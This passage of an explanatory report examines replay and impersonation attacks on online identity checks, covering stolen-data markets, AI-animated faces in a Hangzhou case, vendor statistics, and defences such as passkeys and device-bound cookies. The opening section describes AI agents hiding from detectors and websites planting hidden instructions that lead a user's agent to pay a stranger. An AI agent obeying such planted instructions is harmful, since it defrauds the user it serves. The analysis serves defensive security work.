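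The researchers could still distinguish all six agents from people by combining network data, request headers and browser attributes. Modes meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect, because they changed only some attributes. This agrees with the results of Venugopalan and colleagues. However, the human visits came from the researchers, using two laptops with the same processor. Millions of customers would vary far more, and some would probably resemble an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds the timing of an agent's traffic to these signals.

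Agents also make it harder to decide what a detector should look for. If Ana asks an agent on her laptop to pay a bill, the session is new, comes from her device and has her consent, even though software moves the pointer. A bank that treats every automated session as an attack will block her. But Wang and colleagues note that malicious websites can also manipulate agents with hidden instructions. If such a site caused Ana's agent to send money to a stranger, the payment would come from her browser with her real fingerprint, so neither a matching algorithm nor a consistency check would find anything wrong.

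## Criminal cases and companies' incident reports

FinOrg's records showed that thieves had taken over customers' accounts, but not where they got the customers' data. Criminal cases are better evidence of its source, because police can seize a marketplace and trace its buyers. Companies that sell defences also publish reports of attacks on their clients, but outsiders can rarely check them.

### Where harvested data comes from

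Malicious code copied Ana's data from her laptop, and such code is still common. Programs called infostealers collect saved passwords, cookies and other browser data from infected computers. When Microsoft took legal action against one of them, Lumma, in May 2025, it said it had found more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with Lumma in two months.

Criminals can also rent or buy such tools for phones. The Hacker News' *uCreator Android Spyware Can Steal Telegram 2FA Passwords and Clone WeChat Accounts* (2026) describes a rentable kit that captures login details through altered copies of Telegram. Ahmed's *Android Malware Sold on Telegram Uses Fake Screens to Steal Bank Logins* (2026) describes malware that steals PINs with fake banking screens and gives its buyers remote control of the phone. A thief with remote control has less need for replay, because a login from Ana's phone comes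 from the right device with new measurements.

Phishing pages collect data from people who think they are on a real website. LabHost, a service that police shut down in April 2024, rented out ready-made phishing pages. Europol, the European Union's police agency, linked it to at least 40,000 web addresses and about 10,000 users. London's Metropolitan Police said LabHost had obtained 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords. LabHost also let its users capture one-time codes as victims typed them. One fake page can therefore supply both a relay attack, in which a criminal uses the code on the real site before it expires, and a replay attack, in which the criminal uses the stolen password later, such as the following week.

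Companies that verify identities hold documents and selfies, which intruders can steal in bulk. Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, said in July 2025 that a breach had exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification. That October, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents.

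Criminals can get many pictures without a breach. PYMNTS's *Scammers Tap Social Media Selfies and GenAI to Fuel Fraud* cites Julia Dickson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said criminals steal profile pictures and personal details or buy them on underground markets. Persona (2026), a company that verifies identities for other businesses, has seen packages of personal details, documents and a video selfie on sale for $12.

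Some people supply the data themselves. According to Persona, many of the videos that attackers inject come from people who were tricked into sharing a selfie, or who accepted payment without fully understanding what it was for. In a white paper for Persona, *Identity Muling and Techniques to Combat the Rise of Second-Party Fraud*, DeNicola (2026) describes people who willingly share their identities or complete a verification on a criminal's behalf. A freshness check can expose the replay if someone sells a video and the buyer submits it later. It doesn't help when the seller completes the verification live, because the face, the time and the camera are all real and only the context is false.

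### Genesis Market

Genesis Market was an invitation-only website that opened in 2018 and sold data from infected computers. Each product, which the site called a "bot", was the data from one victim's computer. According to *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (Europol, 2023), buyers received browser fingerprints, cookies, saved logins and autofill form data. Prices ranged from $0.70 to several hundred dollars, depending on the amount and kind of data.

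The cookies made these packages much more useful than a list of passwords. When Ana logs in, her bank gives her browser a session cookie. Until the cookie expires, the browser can present it instead of logging in again. A thief with a working copy may not need her password or the code from her phone, because the copy contains the same genuine data the bank issued to Ana.

Genesis also supplied a browser that imitated the victim's, the kind of fraud browser that Kalantari and colleagues tested. In the earlier risk-score example, an attacker who copied both Ana's fingerprint and her cookie would get only the 30 points for an unfamiliar network address, too few for the bank to ask for a code.

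The malware stayed on the victim's computer and kept sending data, so a buyer would receive the new password if the victim changed it. This weakens defences that rely on stolen data becoming outdated. For example, a rule that rejects fingerprints with an old browser version would fail if the buyer had also received the new version.

The US Department of Justice (2023), in *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, says Genesis offered data from more than 1.5 million computers, including over 80 million sets of login details. The department says the device fingerprints and cookies sold there could get buyers past websites' anti-fraud systems. Its account is the clearest official evidence that criminals sold stolen data for use in replay attacks.

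In April 2023 the FBI and the Dutch police led an operation in 17 countries against the site. Europol counted 119 arrests and 208 searches, and US authorities seized 11 of the site's web addresses. A version on Tor, a network that hides where a site is hosted, stayed online, and its operators later put the business up for sale. Rivals such as Russian Market kept selling infostealer data. The operation closed the main site and probably frightened some customers, but Microsoft's count of Lumma infections two years later suggests that plenty of stolen data was still available to sell.

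*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) studied this trade before the takedown, on an unnamed, invitation-only Russian platform that offered profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. An ordinary thief has to infect computers, sort the results and work out how to imitate each victim. In impersonation as a service, the platform does this work, and the buyer only has to choose a victim and load the profile. In the paper's model, the profiles include behavioural fingerprints as well as passwords, cookies and device details.

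Their second study, *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), measured what buyers wanted. Over 161 days, Campobasso and Allodi found that 1,193 of 11,357 advertised profiles were sold, about one in ten. They estimated that the whole market sold up to about 700 profiles a day. Most profiles for sale were European, but buyers disproportionately chose North American victims and profiles with access to cryptocurrency accounts.

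These results show why the Genesis figures should not be read as a count of attacks. If only one advertised profile in ten finds a buyer, 1.5 million infected computers could mean 150,000 sales. Some of those buyers will have got into several accounts and some into none. The one-in-ten rate comes from a few months of trading and may not hold for the whole time Genesis operated, but the number of profiles on sale is clearly a poor estimate of the number used.

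### Animated photographs in Hangzhou

Breaches and social media mostly supply still pictures, which can't nod or blink. In October 2026, Chinese media reported a case in which two men had used AI to make such pictures do both. Ma, Yu and Wang (2026) give the most detailed account in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, a report for China National Radio.

The defendants, surnamed Zhang and Wang, obtained strangers' phone numbers, profile photographs and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used AI to turn the photographs into videos of the faces making the movements required by a shopping platform's liveness check. They then used a virtual camera on a phone to supply each video in place of the real camera's picture. Once inside an account, they copied and sold the delivery address and the list of items in the shopping basket. They also charged other people for passing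 identity checks under false names.

According to 法治网's *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), a commentary on the website of China's *Legal Daily*, the two defendants broke into nearly 30 accounts. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court found that they had infringed many people's rights over their personal information and harmed the public interest. It imposed civil remedies, ordering them to apologise publicly and pay 5,857 yuan (roughly $800) in public-interest damages.

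The attack combined stolen and synthetic data to pass two checks. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, explained to Ma and colleagues that face verification checks whether the person is the right one and whether they are alive. The stolen photograph passed the first check because it showed the account holder's face, and the generated movement passed the second, although the account holder had never made it. A pure replay would have used a real nod as well, whereas a purely synthetic attack would have used a face that belonged to nobody.

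Because the videos were new, a search for repeated recordings would have found no match. A detector of synthetic media could have flagged them, and checking the camera could also have exposed the attack.

Asking for the movements in a random order would have helped little, because nodding, blinking and shaking the head have only six possible orders, and an attacker could prepare a video for each. Wei Jiaqi, an expert at a security company, said in *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级* (Cui, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that AI can now produce a convincing moving face from a single photograph and simulate the required actions. Wei argued that face verification is still useful if companies don't treat it as absolutely reliable.

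The case shows only that the attack worked against one platform's face check. An employee of a large bank told Ma and colleagues that banks may also examine image noise, lighting, skin texture and depth. Zhang pointed out that such checks cost money, so a company may not be able to run the complex ones on every request. A shopping platform has less reason than a bank to pay for them, since what it protects is usually worth less. But the Hangzhou defendants didn't need to take money from the accounts, because they could sell the addresses.

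Other people have built the camera-replacement step into a ready-made toolkit. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, August 2026) describes a toolkit, found by researchers at the news site Cybernews, that makes prepared photos and videos look like a live camera feed. Such a tool can feed in a stolen recording as easily as a deepfake. It lowers the skill an attacker needs, and it supports the European specification's decision to test the route into the data stream separately from the picture. The toolkit's existence doesn't show how many people have used it or how many checks it has defeated.

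### Kasada's 98%

No court has examined the evidence behind most companies' incident reports. In the undated post discussed earlier, Kasada describes turning on its product at a large streaming company that already had a bot detector running on its content delivery network (CDN), the servers that deliver a website's pages to visitors. Kasada reports that a spike of bad requests appeared as soon as its product went live, that the requests used harvested and replayed data, and that the existing detector had a false negative rate of 98%.

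Kasada did the counting and sells the product that looked better, but its claim may still be true, since a second detector placed behind the first may well find attacks that nobody had noticed. Kasada also writes in the post that bad requests far outnumbered human ones, which the streaming company could have checked against its own records. For instance, people watch less at four in the morning, so traffic that stays equally high all night is probably automated.

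The percentage is harder to interpret because Kasada's product sat behind the earlier detector and would normally have received only the requests that detector let through. Suppose the first detector blocks 900,000 bad requests and lets through 100,000, along with 2,000 requests from people. The second detector then receives 102,000 requests, 98% of them bad, even though the first detector's false negative rate is only 10% (100,000 out of a million).

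Kasada's post gives no counts, including the number of blocked requests, so a reader can't tell whether 98% is the share of attacks that the first detector missed or the share of the remaining traffic that was bad. Kasada may have obtained the number of blocked requests from the CDN and calculated the miss rate correctly.

The post also doesn't explain how Kasada recognised replay. According to the post, the company's tests can verify that data was generated in real time, but a request that fails such a test might contain either a recording or invented values. Kasada could have told them apart by matching the requests with earlier sessions, finding the same measurements arriving repeatedly, or obtaining the attackers' script. The post mentions none of these methods. It also doesn't report how many honest viewers the new product blocked, which would show whether some of the requests in the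 red spike on its chart came from people.

The incident is therefore reasonable evidence that one company's detector missed much automated traffic. It is much weaker evidence that replay caused the failure, and the 98% figure is not a reliable estimate for other detectors.

### Akamai's attack on a bank

Akamai, which runs a large content delivery network and sells bot detection, gives more detail about an attack on a North American bank in April 2024. According to *Defend Against Account Abuse in Financial Services* (Lyons and Gao, 2024), the attackers tried stolen usernames and passwords on the bank's login page, a technique called credential stuffing. They began slowly, averaging 0.5 requests a second and peaking at 1.3, to stay below banks' limits on repeated attempts.

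When Akamai blocked the bots, the attackers refined their telemetry into what Lyons and Gao call "highly realistic simulations of human interactions". They also mixed in logins by real people. Akamai divided a 48-hour period into three waves. In the first, its bot detector stopped the requests that looked most automated, while a second product assessed those that looked more human, using information such as the customer's usual devices and locations. The attackers then slowed down further. Finally, they changed their telemetry again and used more false identities before giving up.

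This is good evidence that attackers respond to a defence by improving their telemetry within days, but it isn't evidence of replay. The word "simulation" suggests that software generated or altered the movements, and Lyons and Gao never say that the attackers used recordings of real customers. The attackers might have used them, since recorded movement is one way to make telemetry more realistic, but the post reports no test that would distinguish a recording from a good imitation.

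The totals are also hard to reconcile with the quoted request rates. Akamai says it stopped 12.7 million requests involving account abuse and 6.9 million from bots in the second quarter of 2024, which averages about 2.5 requests a second. At their early peak of 1.3 requests a second, the attackers would have sent only about 10 million over the whole quarter, and Lyons and Gao say the later waves were slower. Presumably either the totals include other traffic or the quoted rates describe only part of the attack.

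Lyons and Gao report that Akamai's products stopped every wave, but those products also determined which requests counted as malicious. F5's data has the same weakness. The bank could have tested the claim by counting the customers who later reported a theft and those who complained that they couldn't log in, but the post gives neither number.

### How labels change the count

The Hangzhou attack could correctly be counted as a deepfake, an injection attack, identity theft or an account takeover, so companies that use different labels may not be counting the same thing. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to address this. According to *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026), it is meant to give companies a common language for selfie fraud. Persona says the taxonomy comes with a dataset and reflects the attacks the company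 sees every day.

Persona counted just over 27 million fraudulent selfies from early 2026 and classified each one by how it entered the system and by whether it contained AI-generated content.

| How the selfie entered | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection behind the camera | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

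In these data, AI appears in nearly a quarter of selfie fraud, injection in 13.8% and injected deepfakes in 3.5%, but none of these figures measures replay. The closest is the 10.3% for injected selfies without AI content, which Persona describes as videos of real people. Replays also make up some of the 66.2% in the cell above, since attackers film recordings playing on other screens, but that cell includes masks, paper pictures and live video as well. Replay's share of the total could therefore be little more than 10%, or several times that.

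Biometric Update's *Persona sees ‘fraud slop’ pale next to simple presentation attacks* (2026) reports that injection accounted for 10.3% of the attempts, or 2.8 million. This figure leaves out another 952,000 injection attempts, which used AI content.

Persona reports that attackers injected videos of real people nearly three times as often as AI selfies, and suggests that they were trying to avoid AI-specific checks. This is plausible and fits the theory that genuine data contains no signs of synthesis. But this ratio depends on how well Persona's models recognise AI content. An injected deepfake caught only because of its virtual camera might have been counted as a video of a real person. If the models missed half of the injected AI selfies, the true number of AI selfies would be about 1.9 million, and the two kinds would be almost equally common.

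Other companies divide the attacks differently. Entrust's *Rise of Sophisticated Fraud and Deepfakes at Scale* (2024) attributed 40% of video biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes. Its *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) linked deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts. The first figure covers only video and the second covers biometric fraud in general, so together they don't show whether deepfakes became less common. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also counts AI-made documents as deepfakes, and puts them at 11.9% of deepfake fraud in 2025. The identity company Veriff reports that one in 25 verification attempts is an impersonation, according to Biometric Update's *Impersonation, emulators and ecommerce lead sophisticated fraud trends*. That category could include replays, deepfakes and people who simply resemble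 the victim.

Research datasets can have the same gap. *ForensicZoom* (2026) tests a detector on about 2.05 million identity checks from a commercial platform and sorts the attacks into AI forgeries and presentation attacks. An animated photograph like those in Hangzhou counts as an AI forgery, and a video replayed on a screen counts as a presentation attack. An unedited video of a real person, injected in place of the camera feed, fits neither category, although such videos outnumber injected deepfakes in Persona's data.

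Better labels would make these counts comparable, but they still wouldn't show how often replay succeeds. Persona counted only selfies that failed its checks, so any replay that passed is missing from the 27 million. It also counted every attempt, so one person who tried five times appears five times, and clients who set stricter thresholds contribute more failures. The police cases cover only criminals who were caught. Genesis Market and the Hangzhou case show how people steal real data and use it to pass as its owners, but not how many attacks there were in total or what share worked.

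A company can't reliably infer a trend in attacks from the number it blocks, either. Suppose attackers send 1,000 replays in January and the company's detector catches 800. In February they send 2,000 better ones and it catches 400. Going by blocked attacks, the company will report that replay attacks have halved, even though the number that got through has risen from 200 to 1,600.

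## Technical designs that tie data to a moment and a device

A bank can design its login so that old data no longer works, rather than trying to recognise replays by how they look. Its server can keep a record of what it has received and reject repeats, or it can require an answer that only Ana's device can give during the current session. The evidence for such designs comes mostly from specifications and proofs, which show what a design guarantees if its assumptions hold. Engineers who have deployed these designs have also reported where the designs failed.

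### Remembering what has already arrived

Fingerprint, a company that identifies browsers for websites, added a replay cache to its service in July 2025. The company's *Introducing Ingress Replay Protection* (2025) describes the attack the cache is meant to catch, in which someone records the payload, the full set of measurements that a real browser sends to Fingerprint, and later sends it again. Because the data is genuine, the attacker receives the victim's visitor identifier and passes the checks for bots and tampered browsers.

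The company's servers now take identifiers such as hashes from each payload and keep them for a short time. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and almost any change to the data changes the hash. If an identifier reappears in a suspicious pattern, the server marks the request as replayed but doesn't block it by default. The bank that uses the service can see the mark, but the attacker gets no hint that the copy failed.

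A thief who holds a recording can send it, and the only obstacle is the server's cache of hashes from earlier payloads, which it keeps only briefly. If the cache keeps hashes for ten minutes, the server will accept a copy that arrives an hour later unless it also rejects old payloads, as in Needham and Schroeder's register for electronic mail. Fingerprint doesn't mention such a rule.

Keeping hashes for longer takes more storage. A service that receives 1,000 payloads a second and stores a 32-byte hash of each needs about 19 megabytes for ten minutes and about a terabyte for a year. A large company could store that much, but the cache would still miss altered copies. If the hash covers the pointer path, moving one point by one pixel changes the hash. The cache also can't recognise a stolen payload the first time the service receives it, for instance when malware has blocked the original.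 Fingerprint gives no figures for how many replays its cache catches, or how often it wrongly flags legitimate repeats, such as a browser resending data after a dropped connection.

### Running the page's code again

An execution check requires a result that an old recording can't contain. The server puts a new random value into the page's code, and the browser has to run the code and return an answer that depends on the value. Suppose the bank's script multiplies each pointer coordinate by a number chosen for the visit, 7 on Monday and 12 on Thursday. A position of 30 pixels arrived as 210 on Monday. If the stranger resends 210 on Thursday, the server divides it by 12 and gets 17.5, which isn't a whole number of pixels.

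This stops a script that only resends Monday's payload. But an attacker who works out the formula can multiply the old coordinates by 12. It may be easier to open the page in a real browser and replay the movements there, as Sadeghpour's ReBot did, because the page's own code then does the multiplication. The check shows that code ran during this visit, but not that a person moved the mouse. Companies can make attackers work harder by making the code hard to read and changing it often, but they can't keep a secret in it, because everything the code uses is on the visitor's machine.

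Kasada's real-time tests, called "Proof of Execution", combine techniques in the browser and on the server. The only evidence for them is Kasada's own account, which doesn't explain the techniques or cite an independent test, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the tests would detect old movements replayed in a real browser.

### Passkeys

A passkey supplies the missing secret. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published the current specification, *Web Authentication* (2026), usually called WebAuthn, as a recommendation in August 2026.

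To register a passkey, Ana visits the bank's site and the server sends a random challenge. An authenticator, which may be part of her laptop or phone or a separate USB key, prompts her to confirm with a fingerprint or PIN. It then creates a private key, which signs messages and stays with the authenticator, and a matching public key. The public key can check those signatures but can't produce them, so the bank can safely store it with her account.

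At each login, the server sends a new challenge, which is 32 random bytes in the specification's example. Ana confirms again, and the authenticator signs data that depends on the challenge and on the website's identity. The server verifies the signature with her public key and checks that the challenge is the one it just sent. A thief who recorded all of Monday's login can't reuse it on Thursday, because the recorded signature covers Monday's challenge and signing the new one requires the private key.

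Passkeys also resist the relays that phishing pages use to capture passwords and codes. The browser and the authenticator let a website use only the keys that belong to it, so a fake bank page can't get a signature made with the real bank's key. This protection depends on the browser correctly reporting which site requested the signature, and an attacker who controls Ana's browser can make it report the wrong one.

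A passkey isn't always tied to one device. Synced passkeys are available on all of a person's devices. This helps if Ana loses her phone, but it also means that copies of the key exist outside the hardware that created it. WebAuthn also permits authenticators that run as ordinary software. The specification describes an employer posting security keys, each with a device-bound passkey already on it, to staff who need stronger protection.

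### Cookies that need a key

A passkey protects the login but not the session cookie that the server issues afterwards. Lock (2026), in *Understanding Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, calls this cookie a bearer token because the server accepts it from anyone who has it.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) tie a session to the device that started it. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a first public draft, sets out the design. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes how it works at Report URI, a web-security service.

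When Ana logs in, the server offers DBSC and sends a challenge. Chrome has the laptop's security hardware create a key pair for this session. On Windows this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and on a Mac it is the Secure Enclave. The private key can't leave the hardware. Chrome returns the public key and a signature on the challenge. The server checks the signature, stores the key and issues a short-lived cookie alongside the usual one.

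When the short-lived cookie expires, Chrome holds back the request that needed it and asks the server for a replacement. The server answers with a new challenge, Chrome signs it with the session's private key, and the server verifies the signature with the public key on file. The server then issues a new cookie, and Chrome sends the delayed request without Ana having to do anything.

Suppose the short-lived cookie lasts ten minutes and malware copies all of Ana's cookies at nine o'clock on Monday. The thief can use them until ten past nine at the latest. After that, the server requires a signature, and the key needed to make it is still inside Ana's laptop. Cookies that wait days for a buyer, as on Genesis Market, would not open this session.

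However, the server must require the short-lived cookie. Chrome for Developers' *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* says Chrome sometimes falls back to the long-lived cookie if there is one, for example when the short-lived cookie is a third-party cookie and the user blocks those. If the bank then accepts the long-lived cookie alone, a thief can present it too.

DBSC also doesn't verify who logged in. If the stranger has Ana's password and Monday's telemetry, and the bank asks for nothing else, the stranger can start a new session on another laptop, and the bank will bind that session to the stranger's key. The same happens when a criminal relays a password and one-time code from a phishing page, because the criminal's browser is the one that logs in. The FIDO Alliance therefore treats session binding as a complement to passkeys.

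### How far DBSC had spread by late 2026

*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced Chrome's plan to release Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in February. By April it was publicly available to Windows users on Chrome 146, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), a Google post. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google Workspace, 2026) announced general availability for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows on 28 May. Google switched it on by default, and administrators could not turn it off.

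Macs are further behind. *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in August that Chrome had supported DBSC on Macs since version 147, but that Google was still switching it on for one group of users at a time. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme reports that his own Mac was in a control group. Chrome on that Mac received the server's offer but couldn't create a hardware key, and it stopped without an error message.

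A website has to support DBSC as well. Report URI began offering it at every login on 1 September, and three weeks later 67.7% of its active sessions were using it, while the rest still used ordinary cookies (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Most of its users are security professionals and developers, so a bank's share could be quite different. Helme believes Report URI was one of the first sites outside Google to deploy DBSC for all its users, which suggests that most websites had not started.

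There is little public evidence of how much theft DBSC prevents. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figures. Comparing protected and unprotected sessions could mislead, since people with newer computers may get malware more or less often than others. The control group on Macs could solve this problem if Google assigns people to it at random. Publishing the rate of session theft in each group would show the effect of DBSC more clearly.

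### Mistakes in a correct design

Helme's account of the Report URI trial shows how a sound protocol can fail in use. At first, the server stored each session's DBSC record with its other session data. Straight after login, the browser registered its key while loading the next page. The process serving that page read the session data before the registration finished and saved it afterwards, which erased the new record. The server then found no key on file and accepted an ordinary cookie, as it would from a browser without DBSC. Nothing looked wrong because the server's logs showed successful registrations.

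Other errors produced false alarms. In one case, Chrome started to renew a cookie and sent another request 205 milliseconds later. The new cookie arrived after 1,235 milliseconds, so this request correctly carried the old one. The server treated the old cookie as stolen and logged the user out. The team had rarely seen this fault on its own machines, where a renewal took a couple of milliseconds. The server now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time.

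The server also used to end a session when a browser signed an out-of-date challenge. A contributor to the project found that this was logging out real users, often because of two simultaneous requests to renew the cookie. The server had checked the signature before the challenge, so these browsers had already proved they held the right key. The server now sends them a new challenge and lets them try again.

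With cryptography, a bank doesn't have to rely on statistics to distinguish Ana's pointer path from a copy of it. The bank still has to measure its false positive rate, because slow networks and programming errors can make an authentic session fail the cryptographic check.

### FBAN: a challenge mixed into behaviour

Passkeys and DBSC sign a challenge but don't use behavioural data. *FBAN* (Xiong, Miyaji and Chen, 2026) describes a protocol that combines signed challenges with behavioural data. It repeatedly checks that the person using a phone touches the screen the way its owner does, without letting the server see the touches. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data and get an encrypted result. Only the phone has the secret key that decrypts the result.

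For each check, the server chooses a new session number, a list of random numbers called a mask, and another random number called a pad. It sends the session number and mask to the phone and keeps the pad secret. The phone turns three recent finger strokes into whole numbers, adds the mask, encrypts the result and sends it back. Without decrypting anything, the server subtracts the mask and runs its model, which gives 1 for the owner and 0 for anyone else. It adds the pad to this decision and returns the encrypted total. The phone decrypts the total and sends it back. The server then subtracts the pad and accepts if the result is 1.

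An old transcript fails for two reasons. First, it contains the wrong mask. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 255 and then start again at 0. On Monday, Ana's stroke had a speed of 40 and the mask was 25, so the recording contains 65 in encrypted form. If Thursday's mask is 90, the server subtracts 90 from 65 and gets 231 after wrapping round, so the model receives a speed almost six times hers.

The second reason is that the server's reply contains a new secret pad, which a thief can't decrypt without the phone's key. Xiong and colleagues prove that a thief without the key can do essentially no better than guess the answer. For a 64-bit pad, a guess is right about once in 18 billion billion attempts. The server also refuses session numbers it has seen before.

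The proof covers only attackers without the secret key. Malware that can use the key on Ana's phone could take her old strokes, add the new mask, encrypt them and decrypt the server's reply. The model would then receive an exact replay, and the false-positive limit would apply again.

A dishonest phone could forge an acceptance under the scheme's own arithmetic, although Xiong and colleagues also write that the pad prevents this. If the strokes fail, the decision is 0 and the total equals the pad. A modified app could add 1 before sending the total back, and the server would read this as an acceptance. Whoever controlled the phone's key would not need recordings of Ana. The server could prevent this by choosing two unrelated random numbers and returning one for acceptance and the other for rejection, because a phone that received one couldn't work out the other.

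The accuracy tests used other people's touches, not replays. On data from 470 iPhone users, the equal error rate was 1.18%. With the threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand, the system rejected the real owner 9.07% of the time. At that rate, an owner checked ten times a day would be rejected at least once on about 61% of days, assuming the checks are independent.

Encryption also slowed a full check from 0.56 seconds to 73.25 seconds. Xiong and colleagues propose running the encrypted check periodically or when something else looks risky. A thief could finish a bank transfer in 73 seconds, so the bank would have to delay the payment until the result arrived.

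### Attestation on phones

All these designs are stronger if the bank knows what kind of device holds the key. Attestation gives the bank a signed statement about the device. In WebAuthn, for example, an authenticator can send the bank proof of its own origin and characteristics when Ana registers. Apple and Google offer similar services for phone apps.

In a typical design, the bank sends a nonce and the phone's hardware or operating system returns a signed statement that includes it. The statement identifies the app and indicates whether the phone passed certain security checks. The bank verifies the signature with a certificate that traces back to the maker of the phone or of its operating system.

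Attestation would make a stolen video of Ana's face harder to use. The thief can buy a phone that passes attestation, but its operating system should stop other software from replacing the camera's picture. The thief would then have to play the video on a screen in front of the camera, where liveness detection works much better. Attestation can therefore turn an injection attack back into a presentation attack. It provides different evidence from the tests for virtual cameras described earlier, which rely on information from a browser the attacker may control.

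On a rooted phone, where the user has removed the operating system's restrictions, software may be able to replace the camera's picture. Attestation can detect such a phone if protected hardware checks the operating system as it starts. It is less reliable if the check runs in software that the attacker can alter, or if the attacker exploits a fault to gain control after the phone has started. A bank that refuses all rooted phones will also refuse honest customers who modified their own, but it could offer them another way to authenticate, such as a security key or a branch visit.

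### Signed pictures and the Nikon case

Some cameras sign pictures so that anyone can check them later. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The camera calculates a hash of the picture and uses a private key to sign the hash along with information about how the picture was taken. A certificate identifies the key's owner. If someone changes a pixel afterwards, the picture no longer matches the signed hash.

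The signature can show that a particular camera produced a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. If someone photographs a forged picture on a screen, the signature is still correct, because the camera did capture the light in front of it. Detecting the screen then means looking for moiré patterns or missing depth, as in liveness detection.

A camera's signature, like any other, doesn't show that the data is fresh. For a bank login, the camera would also have to sign a nonce from the bank.

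Nikon first offered C2PA signing, mainly for media organisations and creators, in an August 2025 update for its Z6III camera. It confirmed a fault on 4 September, eight days after the update, and suspended the service the next day. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) links the fault to the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, had shown that the camera would combine an unsigned picture with a new shot and sign the result.

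Horshack's first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a second, in which the camera signed an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. This was much more serious, because the one thing the signature was supposed to prove, that the camera had captured the picture, was false. The file also had none of the marks that a photographed screen leaves.

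Suspending the service stopped more users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign pictures. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* argues that Nikon had to revoke the existing certificates because pictures signed through the fault would otherwise still pass as valid after a repair. Nikon then confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

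Revocation works only if the software that checks a picture also checks whether its certificate is still valid. heise's *Photo news* reports that some verification sites went on accepting the falsified pictures. Revocation can also hurt honest photographers, because signatures made by exploiting the fault can't be distinguished by their certificate from genuine ones.

### Objections to device binding

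Malware on the victim's device is the most serious of these problems. W3C's DBSC draft acknowledges that the design won't protect a session while an attacker is present on the device. The key can't leave the hardware, but any program running under Ana's account can probably request a signature from it. The draft argues that malware then has to act on her laptop, where it is easier to detect, instead of sending her cookies elsewhere. This should also make attacks more expensive, because a seller can copy stolen cookies for any number of buyers, but a buyer who needs signatures depends on the laptop staying on and infected. Remote-control malware, like the kind already sold for Android, would still work.

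DBSC also assumes that the device was free of malware at login. Malware already on the device can register a key the attacker controls, and the server can't detect this. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is working on a way to bind sessions to a key the website already trusts, such as one in a hardware security key.

No kind of key stops a relay through a willing participant, such as someone paid to complete an identity check for a criminal, because that person's own phone signs the new challenge.

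People without suitable hardware keep their access under DBSC, because a browser that doesn't support it falls back to an ordinary cookie, which a thief can still steal and replay. If the server has a key on file for Ana's session, a thief can't pass it off as unbound, but can look for victims whose sessions were never bound. A bank could ask for a second proof of identity before large payments from unbound sessions.

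Google is considering keys held in software for such devices. Helme refused to add them to Report URI's code, arguing that a server might mistake a software key for a hardware one. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that software alone can't reliably stop malware from taking cookies, and a key stored in ordinary files would face much the same threat. A software key might still stop thieves whose malware copies only cookies, as long as the server records whether the key is held in software or hardware.

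Chrome creates a separate key for every DBSC session and sends the website no device identifier or attestation, so websites can't use the keys to follow Ana from one session to another. Without attestation, the bank also has no proof that her key is in a TPM. The W3C draft lets each browser decide how to protect keys, and accepts protection by the operating system as well as by special hardware. To verify where the key is stored, the bank would have to collect attestation, which would tell it more about her device.

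The conflict is sharper when one login serves several websites. Malware with brief access to Ana's laptop could use her existing login to open a session on a second site and bind it to a key of its own. Under the draft, both sites use the key from the first login to prevent this, but a shared key could reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. Both sites therefore have to declare the link publicly, and the second site must already know which key to expect.

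Finally, device binding makes banks and their customers depend on a few manufacturers. DBSC needs a browser that supports it, which in 2026 mainly meant Google's. Attestation depends on certificates from the companies that make the devices or their operating systems, and those companies decide which devices pass. WebAuthn leaves more choice, because Ana can use a USB key from another maker. A bank can reduce the risk further by registering two authenticators from different makers for each customer. If one has a fault like Nikon's and the bank stops trusting it, customers can still log in with the other.
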